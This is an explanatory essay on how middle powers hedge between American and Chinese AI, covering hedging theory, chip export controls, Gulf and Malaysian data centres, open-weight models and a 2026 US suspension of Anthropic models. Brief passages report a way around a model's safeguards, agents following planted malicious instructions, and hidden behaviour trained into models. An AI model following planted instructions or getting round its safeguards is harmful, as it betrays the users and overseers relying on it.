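# Hedging as a state strategy, and how middle powers hedge between American and Chinese AI

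## What hedging is and why states do it

In international relations, a state hedges when it refuses to side with either of two rival great powers, takes benefits from both, and keeps a fallback in case relations with one of them go wrong. The word comes from finance, where an investor who fears a loss on one holding takes an offsetting position elsewhere. *Choosing not to choose* (Figiaconi, 2025) reports that scholars of foreign policy began using it in the late 1990s. Most Southeast Asian governments were then cultivating both the United States and China without lining up with either, and neither of the two standard terms for what a weaker state does between strong ones described this.

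The rivalry between the United States and China now extends to artificial intelligence. Governments in Southeast Asia, India and the Gulf again face a choice between the two when they buy chips, pick models or sign up to standards. Many of these states are middle powers, which have real resources and influence but cannot match either country.

### The two older answers, and a third

A government in Kuala Lumpur or Hanoi cannot know whether the United States or China will dominate Asia in twenty years, or how either would then treat a small partner. If it backs the loser, it makes an enemy of the winner. Even a winning patron may drag it into a war (entrapment) or lose interest and leave (abandonment). Malaysia has some experience of abandonment. Britain, which had a defence agreement with it from 1957, decided in 1968 to pull back from "east of Suez". The Nixon Doctrine of 1969 then led to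 the withdrawal of American troops from the Asian mainland.

Balancing means arming, or siding with another power, against a stronger or more threatening one, as when a state joins Washington to hold back Beijing. Bandwagoning means siding with the strong or threatening power itself, for profit or safety, as when a state defers to Beijing in return for trade or a peaceful border. The same alliance can fit either label, depending on which power is the reference point. Some scholars describe Australia's alliance with the United States as balancing against China, while others describe it as bandwagoning with the United States.

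Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, has shaped the study of hedging more than anyone else. His *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* (2025) defines hedging as a way of seeking insurance when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. A hedging state does three things at the same time. It practises active neutrality by repeatedly saying that it is not taking sides. It pursues inclusive diversification, widening its economic and strategic ties so that no single partner can coerce it. It also makes adaptive offsets, which are measures that counteract each other, such as deferring to a power on one question and defying it on another. Together, these are meant to reduce the state's risk and preserve a fallback while it still benefits from its relationships.

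Vietnam's 2019 defence white paper is a good example of hedging because it combines a declaration of neutrality with a fallback. In it, Vietnam promises to join no military alliance, side with no country against another, host no foreign bases, and neither use nor threaten force. But Vietnam also says it will build defence ties with any power if another country threatens its sovereignty by force.

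Neither Vietnam nor any other government calls this hedging. Officials prefer "independent", "equidistant", "multi-aligned" or, in some capitals, "bamboo diplomacy". Kuik gives a practical reason. If a state announces that it is insuring itself against another country, it reveals its distrust and raises the risk it wanted to lower. The word also sounds two-faced. Analysts therefore have to infer hedging from conduct, and official documents are weaker evidence than they appear. Kuik's own evidence includes Malaysia's 2020 defence white paper, which names no country as a threat and warns instead about rivalry between the big powers. Kuik led the team that wrote it, so its close fit with his theory is unsurprising.

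### Six policies

An earlier version of the theory is more useful for sorting actual policies. *Light or Heavy Hedging* (Kuik and Rozman, 2015) places hedging between full balancing and full bandwagoning, and divides a hedger's policies towards a rising power into two groups. Returns-maximizing options draw benefits from good relations with that power, while risk-contingency options limit the damage if those relations go wrong.

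There are three returns-maximizing options. Economic pragmatism means taking the commercial gains on offer, as in South Korea's approach to the China-launched Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Binding engagement means drawing the power into regular meetings and institutions, which creates channels for complaint and gives it some interest in the existing order. Southeast Asian governments tried this with China, and The Asan Forum's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* describes the aim as socialising it into a responsible great power. Limited bandwagoning means selectively deferring to or cooperating with the power without accepting a subordinate position. Malaysia, for example, was reserved about the American "rebalance" to Asia in the Obama years, partly to avoid provoking Beijing.

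The risk-contingency options correspond to these only roughly. Economic diversification spreads trade and investment to avoid dependence, as Singapore does by keeping economic partnerships with all the powers. Dominance denial uses non-military means to stop any one power from becoming preponderant. Singapore's warm welcome for the American rebalance did this by helping to keep a second great power engaged in the region. Indirect balancing uses military means, such as defence partnerships and better equipment, without openly aiming them at anyone. Malaysia trains and consults with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand under arrangements that mostly predate China's rise, and it can truthfully say they are not about China.

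These policies amount to hedging because the two groups work against each other. Returns-maximizing options please the great power, while risk-contingency options annoy it. On this account, a state that only trades with China, or only arms itself against China, is not hedging.

States also differ in how heavily they hedge. Heavy hedging puts more weight on risk-contingency options, especially political and military ones, than light hedging does. In 2015 Kuik and Rozman classed Malaysia as a light hedger, Singapore and Indonesia as heavier ones, and India as a heavy hedger that might move from hedging to siding with Washington. South Korea was the puzzling case because it hedged rather lightly against China despite being a close American ally with a hostile neighbour to the north.

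### When hedging pays, and what ends it

Kuik and Rozman expect states to hedge more as stakes and uncertainty rise, provided that two or more great powers are competing for influence in a region where no institution can stop strong states from encroaching on weak ones.

Some invented numbers show how the conditions work together. Suppose that siding with the eventual winner is worth 10 to a small state, that siding with the loser costs it 30, and that dealing with both brings in a modest 4 whoever wins. Let p be the chance that the state picks the winner. Then taking a side is the better bet only if

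10p − 30(1 − p) > 4,

which means that p must be above 0.85. Few foreign ministries can be that sure about the next twenty years. If the stakes rise, so that backing the loser costs 70, the state needs to be more than 92.5% sure.

The same calculation shows that a great power can end hedging by punishing it, even while the winner remains uncertain. Suppose that Washington or Beijing turns the state's gain of 4 from dealing with both sides into a loss of 10. With the original stakes, taking a side is then the better choice at any p above one half, so even a slight hunch about the winner is enough reason to take a side.

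Hedging can also end because the uncertainty goes away. Australia's 2016 defence white paper still described relations with both Washington and Beijing as crucial, though in different ways. By 2020 the Australian government was writing openly about coercion and China's pursuit of influence, and was preparing for high-intensity conflict. Kuik treats Australia as a clear case of balancing. The Philippines, which has a dispute with China in the South China Sea, has moved the same way. Malaysia and Vietnam also have disputes there but have continued to hedge, so a dispute with a great power does not by itself end hedging. Most of this literature is about why states hedge, and Korolev's *When Hedging Fails* notes that little systematic work examines why hedging fails.

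Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, uses structural conditions and domestic factors to explain why some states hedge and others do not, and why hedgers differ. Structural conditions, such as the distribution of power and how uncertain it is, largely explain when a state starts or stops hedging. Domestic factors explain how heavily it hedges. Among these, Kuik most stresses legitimation, the need of a ruling elite to justify its authority at home. In his account, the coalition then governing Malaysia hedged lightly because Chinese business mattered to its economic record and because the country's Muslim majority disliked closeness to Washington. Singapore's ruling party drew its authority from keeping a tiny trading state secure and open, and a strong American presence helped with that.

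### The 5G networks

Kuik used fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks to test the domestic half of the theory. The United States regards the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE as security threats, bans them from its own networks, and has pressed other governments to do the same. Every state in Southeast Asia therefore faced similar outside pressure at about the same time. In *Southeast Asian Responses to U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Kuik (2024) found that all the states studied hedged, but in different ways. Vietnam, and to some extent Singapore, hedged more heavily by keeping Chinese firms out of their 5G networks while cooperating with China in other areas. Malaysia and Indonesia hedged more lightly.

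The details support this for the years up to 2024. Viettel, the Vietnamese army's telecoms company, set out to develop its own 5G technology. It said that even its 4G network used no Huawei equipment, according to ISEAS (2019), a research institute in Singapore. In 2020 Vietnam joined Washington's "Clean Network" initiative, which committed it to keeping Huawei and ZTE out of 5G. Singapore's leading operators gave their 5G contracts to Ericsson and Nokia that year, according to The Strategist's *What's next for 5G in Southeast Asia?* Malaysia kept the option of using Huawei open for longer. American and European diplomats were still warning its government about the company when it was planning a second national network. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, interprets this episode as hedging.

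Kuik attributes the differences to how each ruling elite weighed economic gain against security, according to its domestic needs. Vietnam's recent contracts with Chinese firms make this explanation harder to accept as it stands. In April 2025, weeks after the White House announced tariffs on Vietnamese goods, a consortium that included Huawei won a 5G equipment contract worth $23 million. ZTE then won at least two antenna contracts worth a total of more than $20 million. Reuters could not establish that the tariffs caused the shift to Chinese suppliers (*Huawei, ZTE seal 5G deals in Vietnam after US tariffs*, 2025). Guarascio and Nguyen of Reuters reported that by March 2026 a third operator, Mobifone, was discussing a tender that would probably give Chinese firms a substantial part of its network outside the big cities.

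The Communist Party governed Vietnam before and after this turn, and it presumably still wanted to look firm about sovereignty. The visible change was in Vietnam's foreign relations, which had soured with Washington and warmed with Beijing. That suggests outside conditions affect how heavily a state hedges as well as whether it hedges at all. Kuik could reply that a ruling party also needs growth, and that tariffs made cheap equipment and Chinese goodwill more valuable to it. That may be right, but if legitimacy can explain both excluding Huawei and admitting it, the explanation risks fitting any choice the party makes.

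Vietnam's hedge became lighter, but the country did not side with China. Ericsson and Nokia kept the contracts for the core of the network, and Huawei lost several other bids. In February 2026 Hanoi approved Starlink, the American satellite internet service, on preferential terms. The same month, American officials warned a Vietnamese delegation that relying on untrusted suppliers could put future investment at risk. A US official had earlier raised the possibility that Vietnam could lose access to advanced technology.

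### Objections to the concept

Kuik and two of his critics disagree mainly over whether a state must give something up to be hedging. In *Reassessing hedging*, Lim and Cooper (2015) argue that activities that require no sacrifice and force no trade-off in a state's security choices should not count. Nearly every country trades with both the United States and China, so counting such trade as hedging would not help distinguish one country's strategy from another's. Lim and Cooper redefine hedging as signalling that leaves the great powers unsure how far a state shares their security interests. Far fewer states hedge under this definition, because a treaty with Washington or a serious territorial conflict with Beijing has usually already committed a state to one side.

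Kuik's definition meets part of this objection. It excludes a state that merely trades with everyone, because such a state has taken no measure that offsets another, and Kuik describes the risk-contingency options as ones that displease a great power. But he never requires that the hedger suffer any consequences for causing that displeasure. He is also inconsistent about allies. In the 2025 paper, he writes that hedgers are by and large "allergic to alliance", but he also counts Thailand and Türkiye, both American treaty allies, as hedgers. Lim and Cooper would probably exclude both, and their definition is clearer on this point. But it confines hedging to security signals, so adopting it wholesale would leave out much of what states now do about technology.

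Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, worry that counting "indirect" or "limited" balancing as hedging blurs the line between the two. A state could arm heavily against a neighbour, keep trading with it, and still count as a hedger. They propose distinguishing the two by what the state is responding to, with balancing aimed at threats and hedging at risks. A threat comes from a country that seems to have both the intention and the capability to do harm now, while a risk is a possible future harm, judged by its likelihood and severity. They also deny that diversification is hedging, because it spreads exposure without protecting against any particular danger, and they doubt that the definition should include the pursuit of gain.

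Kuik can distinguish hedging from diversification, because in his scheme diversification is only one of three things a hedger must do. His scheme is less clear about the boundary between hedging and balancing. Whether a new frigate counts as "indirect" balancing depends largely on what the defence minister says about it. Haacke and Ciorciari's proposal doesn't remove the difficulty either because, as they acknowledge, governments judge risks and threats subjectively, and risks shade into threats. Putting numbers on alignment doesn't help much. An index at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore offers a range of 45 to 55 as one possible definition of hedging. Brunei scored 45 for 2015–2024 and 43 for 2019–2024, so it would count as a hedger over the ten years but not over the last six, although a two-point difference is unlikely to mean much for its foreign policy.

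A more radical criticism is that hedging is not a strategy at all. Jones and Jenne (2022), in *Hedging and grand strategy in Southeast Asian foreign policy*, call it a residual category and think that scholars credit small states with more design than they have. Kuik concedes much of this, allowing that hedging may be closer to instinct than to a plan and may result from the combined actions of rival ministries. This does little to weaken the concept if hedging is judged by what states do, since a fallback is useful whether or not anyone planned it.

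Kuik and Rozman set out a three-part test in 2015 that holds up against these arguments. A state hedges only if it avoids taking sides, pursues offsetting measures and keeps a fallback. A state that drops any of the three has moved towards balancing or bandwagoning, and one that never had all three was doing something else, such as plain non-alignment. An amendment from Lim and Cooper makes the test stricter and better by counting an offset for little unless the state gives something up or puts something at risk. Vietnam's telecoms policy still passes. Hanoi has joined neither camp, has bought from China despite American warnings, and has European suppliers in the core of its network in case its dealings with China break down. The fallback is usually the hardest part to establish, because a state can sign agreements with all sides and still have no alternative when one supplier stops delivering.

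That danger is acute in AI. An AI service depends on several layers, together called the AI stack: chips, the data centres and cloud services that run them, the models, and the applications that people use. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, and Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and AI Adoption* doubts that hedging will give Southeast Asian states full control of independent stacks. A state can, however, take different layers from different powers. Sellers of the most advanced American chips may need an export licence, which is a government's permission to sell a controlled product abroad, often with conditions attached. Washington can block further shipments by refusing that licence. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes Washington using chip sales as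 a diplomatic tool in the Gulf, while cheap and capable open models from China offer governments there another option. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's continuing permission, so no developer, Chinese or American, can recall a model that is already running on someone else's machines.

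## Chips and data centres: access on American conditions

Washington has more control over chips than over any other layer of the AI stack. The Council on Foreign Relations column *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025) describes advanced chip design as the one ingredient of AI in which the United States has a monopoly, through companies such as Nvidia and AMD. The Gulf states have capital, energy and accommodating regulators, but like Malaysia and its neighbours, they must import the chips. All of them need the American government's consent to fill a large AI data centre with the best hardware.

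### How a buyer gets the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Whether a buyer needs an export licence depends on where the data centre is, where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and who will use the chips.

The current rules date from 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with an American parent are exempt, subject to reporting. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. BIS already required licences for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia, and the United Arab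 Emirates (UAE) has had its own arrangement since July. The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but never came into force in practice.

A company in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur typically first agrees an order with a chip or server maker. The seller then applies to BIS, naming the company that will receive the chips and the companies that will use them. BIS weighs the risk that the chips, or computing time on them, will end up with a Chinese company. If it approves the sale, it can attach conditions on who owns and runs the data centre, how the operator guards and monitors it, and what Chinese equipment it may contain. The host government may also have to make promises. Under a 2024 scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance, it had to assure Washington that the technology would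 be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

The conditions continue to apply after delivery. Under the November rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to provide a "significant" amount of American computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, manages about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

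989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is a small cluster by current standards. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's computing across several linked sites, because BIS counts the sites together. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products to show online shoppers, are exempt.

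A buyer also depends on American companies for maintenance after the purchase. US export controls cover software and technical information as well as hardware, and they apply to replacement chips because each one is a new export. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so moving to Chinese chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. If Washington turned hostile, the installed chips would probably keep running for some years, but their owner would struggle to repair them, replace them or add more.

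### G42 and the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE's main AI company, G42, once bought from both American and Chinese suppliers. Huawei supplied it with servers and other data-centre equipment until American pressure made this difficult. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Huawei hardware, Fortune (2023) reported. The following April, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. CFR says the US government made the removal of Chinese hardware a condition of that investment.

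In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the launch of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 was to lead the work with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* reported that it would use Nvidia's GB300 systems, then the company's most advanced. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported that Washington was considering letting the UAE buy more than a million Nvidia chips. The preliminary terms reportedly allowed 500,000 a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies in the country.

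In October 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports for American companies such as Oracle, while G42's licences were still undecided, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 argued that its security was good enough for it to own the chips as well as house them. The department approved exports to G42 in November, as the company announced in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, and allowed it the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. A rack of 72 draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 would need about 70 megawatts before cooling, or about 7% of the power capacity of the campus's first phase.

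Washington considerably eased its export controls on the UAE in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies can receive advanced chips without a licence. So can eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and two Emirati ones, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence or a place on the approved list. The UAE also joined a group of favoured countries, mostly close American allies, that face fewer controls on military and dual-use goods. Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that Saudi Arabia and Israel are outside that group.

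But the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and they must apply again if they have not become American companies by then. G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. By February 2026, the company had built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres.

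Each concession has therefore led to a request for a larger one. Removing Huawei changed G42's suppliers, and the monitoring let Washington see its operations. A majority sale would give American shareholders control of the UAE's "national AI champion", as the Commerce Department called G42 in 2025, and subject the company more directly to American law, although the data centres would stay on Emirati soil.

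### The war with Iran

The American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 made the UAE more useful to Washington. In the July rule, BIS cited the country's "key role" in the operation among its reasons for easing the controls. But the strikes also made a giant data centre near Abu Dhabi look vulnerable. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed people, the UAE is quietly revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, describes the new design as a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites instead of a single ten-square-mile campus that Iran had named as a target.

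So the war changed where and how the UAE builds, but not whose chips it wants. It also gives some support to the old worry about entrapment, that when a state relies on one great power for a valuable asset, the asset may become a target for that power's enemies. But the UAE has its own quarrels with Iran and would have been exposed anyway.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is following the same path but is less far along. Semafor reported that Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, aims to build 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. In May 2025 Nvidia announced a first sale of 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain. That November the Commerce Department authorised Humain, like G42, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of these chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Humain has not received the exemption that G42 later did, but no one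 has publicly set it a deadline to become American, and the kingdom has kept more of its Chinese technology, including AI models.

### Malaysia

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend AI hardware by 2026 as part of a national AI system. The next day Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei without explaining why. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the trade ministry described the project as a private company's venture that the government had not endorsed.

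The timing suggests that an American warning was the reason. Six days before the announcement, BIS had told companies that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Malaysia also had a fast-growing cluster of data centres full of Nvidia chips, so it had a good deal to lose by using 3,000 units from Huawei.

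In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry tried to reassure Washington further by requiring a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. Chip smuggling was by then an embarrassment in the region. That February, Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips.

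Malaysia came under the licence requirement of November 2026 despite its permit rule, perhaps partly because the rule covers only chips that leave the country. A Chinese company can rent computing time in a Malaysian data centre without moving any chips abroad, and Washington had turned its attention to this practice. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the possible consequences include import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. Malaysia's wider trade is therefore now at risk, as well as its data centres.

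### Could Huawei fill the gap?

Supply is the main obstacle. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but even twice that number would have been smaller than the annual quota under discussion for the UAE alone. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Those chips are also in demand among Chinese companies, which have limited access to Nvidia's products.

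Performance is less of a barrier than it looks, because Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that one 910C had about a third of the computing power of Nvidia's newest chips at the time. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips and delivers about 300 quadrillion operations per second, against 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system. It uses nearly four times as much electricity, or about 2.3 times as much for the same work. A Gulf state with cheap power could accept this more easily than most buyers could. Both companies have since released faster chips.

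For a middle power, Huawei is a plausible source of a few thousand chips for government services or for running existing models, but it cannot replace a campus like Abu Dhabi's at short notice. A small Huawei cluster might still be worth having as insurance, since it would keep essential services going and give local engineers practice with a different system. However, even a small cluster carries a legal risk, because the buyer could lose far more American hardware than the Chinese hardware it gained.

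### Who runs data centres outside the United States

The largest survey of this dependence predates most of these events. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. They searched 193 countries, found projects in 123, and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. Where they could, they recorded each project's investment, its hardware and the nationality of its operator, meaning the company that runs the data centre or provides its cloud services, which may not be the owner. The operator's nationality matters because American and Chinese laws can oblige a company to hand over data that it holds abroad.

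| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but they account for about three quarters of the investment in those whose operator Richardson and colleagues could identify. Every AI project for which the researchers had information on the graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, used American designs. A government that builds a data centre at home to gain independence may therefore end up with American-designed chips and an American operator.

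The figures are rough because more than half of the projects have no identified operator, investment is an imperfect stand-in for computing power, and Chinese projects are under-reported. The finding about chips is probably biased too, since developers have good reason to advertise Nvidia hardware and keep quiet about Huawei's. The paper's figure of 53% for investment under foreign operators also appears to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Without them it would be about 49%. These problems are unlikely to change the broad pattern, though Huawei's chips may have become somewhat more common abroad since 2024.

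Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries in the dataset with both American and Chinese operators, along with Chile, Kenya, Namibia and Norway. In 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the investment that the researchers could link to an operator, and in eight, Chinese companies did.

### The case for the conditions, and the case for Chinese ties

Washington argues that banning chip sales to Chinese companies achieves little if those companies can rent the same chips abroad. BIS fears that the companies will use rented chips to train models that help with weapons, cyberattacks or espionage. CFR reports ample evidence that Chinese firms have used shell companies to reach advanced American chips through cloud providers in Southeast Asia. According to Freifeld, G42's licences were contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. The July exemption leaves the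 end-use controls in place, so G42, too, would now need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company.

This is a good reason for checking customers and tracking chips, but a weaker one for demanding American ownership, because a well-monitored Emirati company could meet the same security requirements. Washington has also been inconsistent about the danger. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, provides for case-by-case review of some chip sales to China itself.

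The buyers' best argument for keeping Chinese ties is that American permission is unreliable. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington announced a cap on chips for most of the world, dropped it, negotiated separate deals in the Gulf, exempted the UAE and then imposed licence requirements on much of Southeast Asia. A data centre is supposed to earn money for longer than any of these policies lasted. The Emirati exemption also faces criticism in the United States, and a later administration could reverse it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has pointed to reported risks of diversion to China and to a stake that, she says, the Emirati royal behind G42 secretly bought in Donald Trump's crypto company.

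Ties to China can also give middle powers leverage in negotiations with the United States. Critics of the Diffusion Rule argued that limits on American chips would push buyers towards Chinese infrastructure, and the Trump administration's Gulf deals partly reflect that fear. The threat was probably weaker than American companies suggested, because Huawei could export few chips, but it still helped the Gulf states secure those deals.

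### Has a state that gives up Huawei taken sides?

On chips alone, the UAE now fails the three-part test for hedging and is siding with Washington. G42 has dropped its Chinese hardware and accepted American monitoring, and it has no comparable supplier if its exemption lapses in April. Semafor described the country in September 2025 as "going all-in on US-made chips".

The UAE as a whole is harder to classify. It still trades heavily with China and in 2024 joined BRICS, whose largest economy is China. Some of its Chinese ties meet the stricter standard that an offset must put something at risk, because American suspicion of them held up G42's licences. The UAE is still hedging in its foreign policy generally, but a fallback has to protect against the specific danger, and trade with China would not supply G42 with chips.

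The UAE has leverage over the Americans that makes a cut-off less likely. It has pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States, and OpenAI and Oracle need the Abu Dhabi project to succeed. But this leverage would not help much if a cut-off came anyway, and the American companies have their own exemptions, so Washington could restrict G42 without affecting them. Huawei's servers had also given G42 something to bargain with, but it could trade them away only once.

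Malaysia has not taken sides. It restricts the re-export of American chips to please Washington while welcoming Chinese investors and customers. Its contacts with Huawei give it the beginnings of a fallback, but it has little Huawei hardware installed. So far this approach has worked less well for Malaysia than concessions have for the UAE, because Malaysian companies must now apply for licences that G42 does not currently need. If those licences come slowly while American cloud companies build freely, American operators will run a growing share of Malaysia's computing power even if its foreign policy does not change.

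## Models: Chinese and home-grown systems as a fallback

A state that cannot replace its Nvidia chips can still choose which models to run on them. Some open-weight models need little hardware. Qwen3-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has about 32 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 64 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single H100. Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy in Singapore. An operator can also keep several models on the same machines, send different tasks to each and drop any that perform poorly.

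The best American models are closed. Their developers keep the parameters on servers they control, and customers use the models over the internet. The developer, or a government with power over it, can end that access within hours. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) presents open models as making hedging more feasible, because a government can adapt several of them to its own languages without depending on one supplier.

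Chinese and home-grown models usually still run on American chips. But the computing limits Washington set in November 2026 apply to Chinese customers, not Chinese models, so a Saudi company can run a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware unless its own licence forbids it.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw a closed model. Its order covered two new systems from the American developer Anthropic: Mythos 5, the company's most advanced, and Fable 5, a more limited version for the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.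 Its older models stayed available.

*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reported that its legal basis was national security export controls. The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It objected that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company was defending its own product, but the government had offered it only verbal evidence.

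One customer's alleged ties to China may also have contributed to the cut-off, which affected every customer. Tom Reed, interviewing the policy writer Anton Leicht for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cited a Wired report that the US government was also unhappy about Mythos access for SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the government alleged had ties to China.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Washington also asked OpenAI in June to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW, the German broadcaster.

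Allied governments had particular reason to be annoyed. Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries would get Mythos (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), an essay from the weekend of the shutdown, described fear and disorientation among allies, and some attempts to protest or negotiate. Leicht, who like Winter-Levy is at the Carnegie Endowment, thought these attempts misread the order, which was about domestic cybersecurity and had not taken allies into account. By October, according to Winter-Levy et al., some governments wanted to build national models, others argued for pooling resources, and many had yet to do anything serious.

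The episode is better evidence of how suddenly a cut-off may come than of how much damage it does. It lasted 18 days, and most users could switch to an older Anthropic model or to another American company. A Chinese model would have been a useful addition only if those had been cut off too. The episode also exposed a gap in the contracts that some middle powers want, in which an American developer promises them the same access as the American market. Leicht pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that the June order would not have breached such a promise, since no market had Fable. Only a model controlled by someone else would have helped.

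### What a downloaded model cannot provide

Capability is the most obvious limit. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht puts open models about a generation behind the best closed ones. The gap matters little for translating forms or summarising reports, but a great deal in cyber defence or financial trading, where a model has to beat an opponent's. Size is also a limit. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least 13 H100s just to load.

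Running a Chinese model on domestic servers keeps users' data out of China, unlike using a Chinese company's app, but the model retains whatever its developer trained into it. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested agents built on DeepSeek's models and found them, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The models also repeated Chinese government narratives more often. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result, and the models are now old, but a host government would still be wise to run its own tests. Further training can remove much of the censorship. Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to find, because nobody can read a model's parameters the way an engineer reads source code.

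Few governments require developers to do this checking for them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in places that host no frontier developer, including India, Singapore and the UAE. Outside the European Union, it found no binding requirement for developers to have their models evaluated.

Downloading an open model also doesn't guarantee access to the next version. Chatham House warns that reliance on open models such as DeepSeek's may itself be a form of dependence. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht wrote in mid-2026 that Chinese firms seemed to be abandoning their commitment to open release. That was too sweeping, since some were still publishing strong models late in the year, but users can't make them continue.

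Chinese developers may also be unable to keep up. Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026) reports that American officials and companies accuse them of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and that Beijing rejects the charge. If the accusation is true and American companies stop the practice, new Chinese models will improve more slowly. The copy in Singapore would still work as well as when it arrived, but it would become less useful each year compared with American models.

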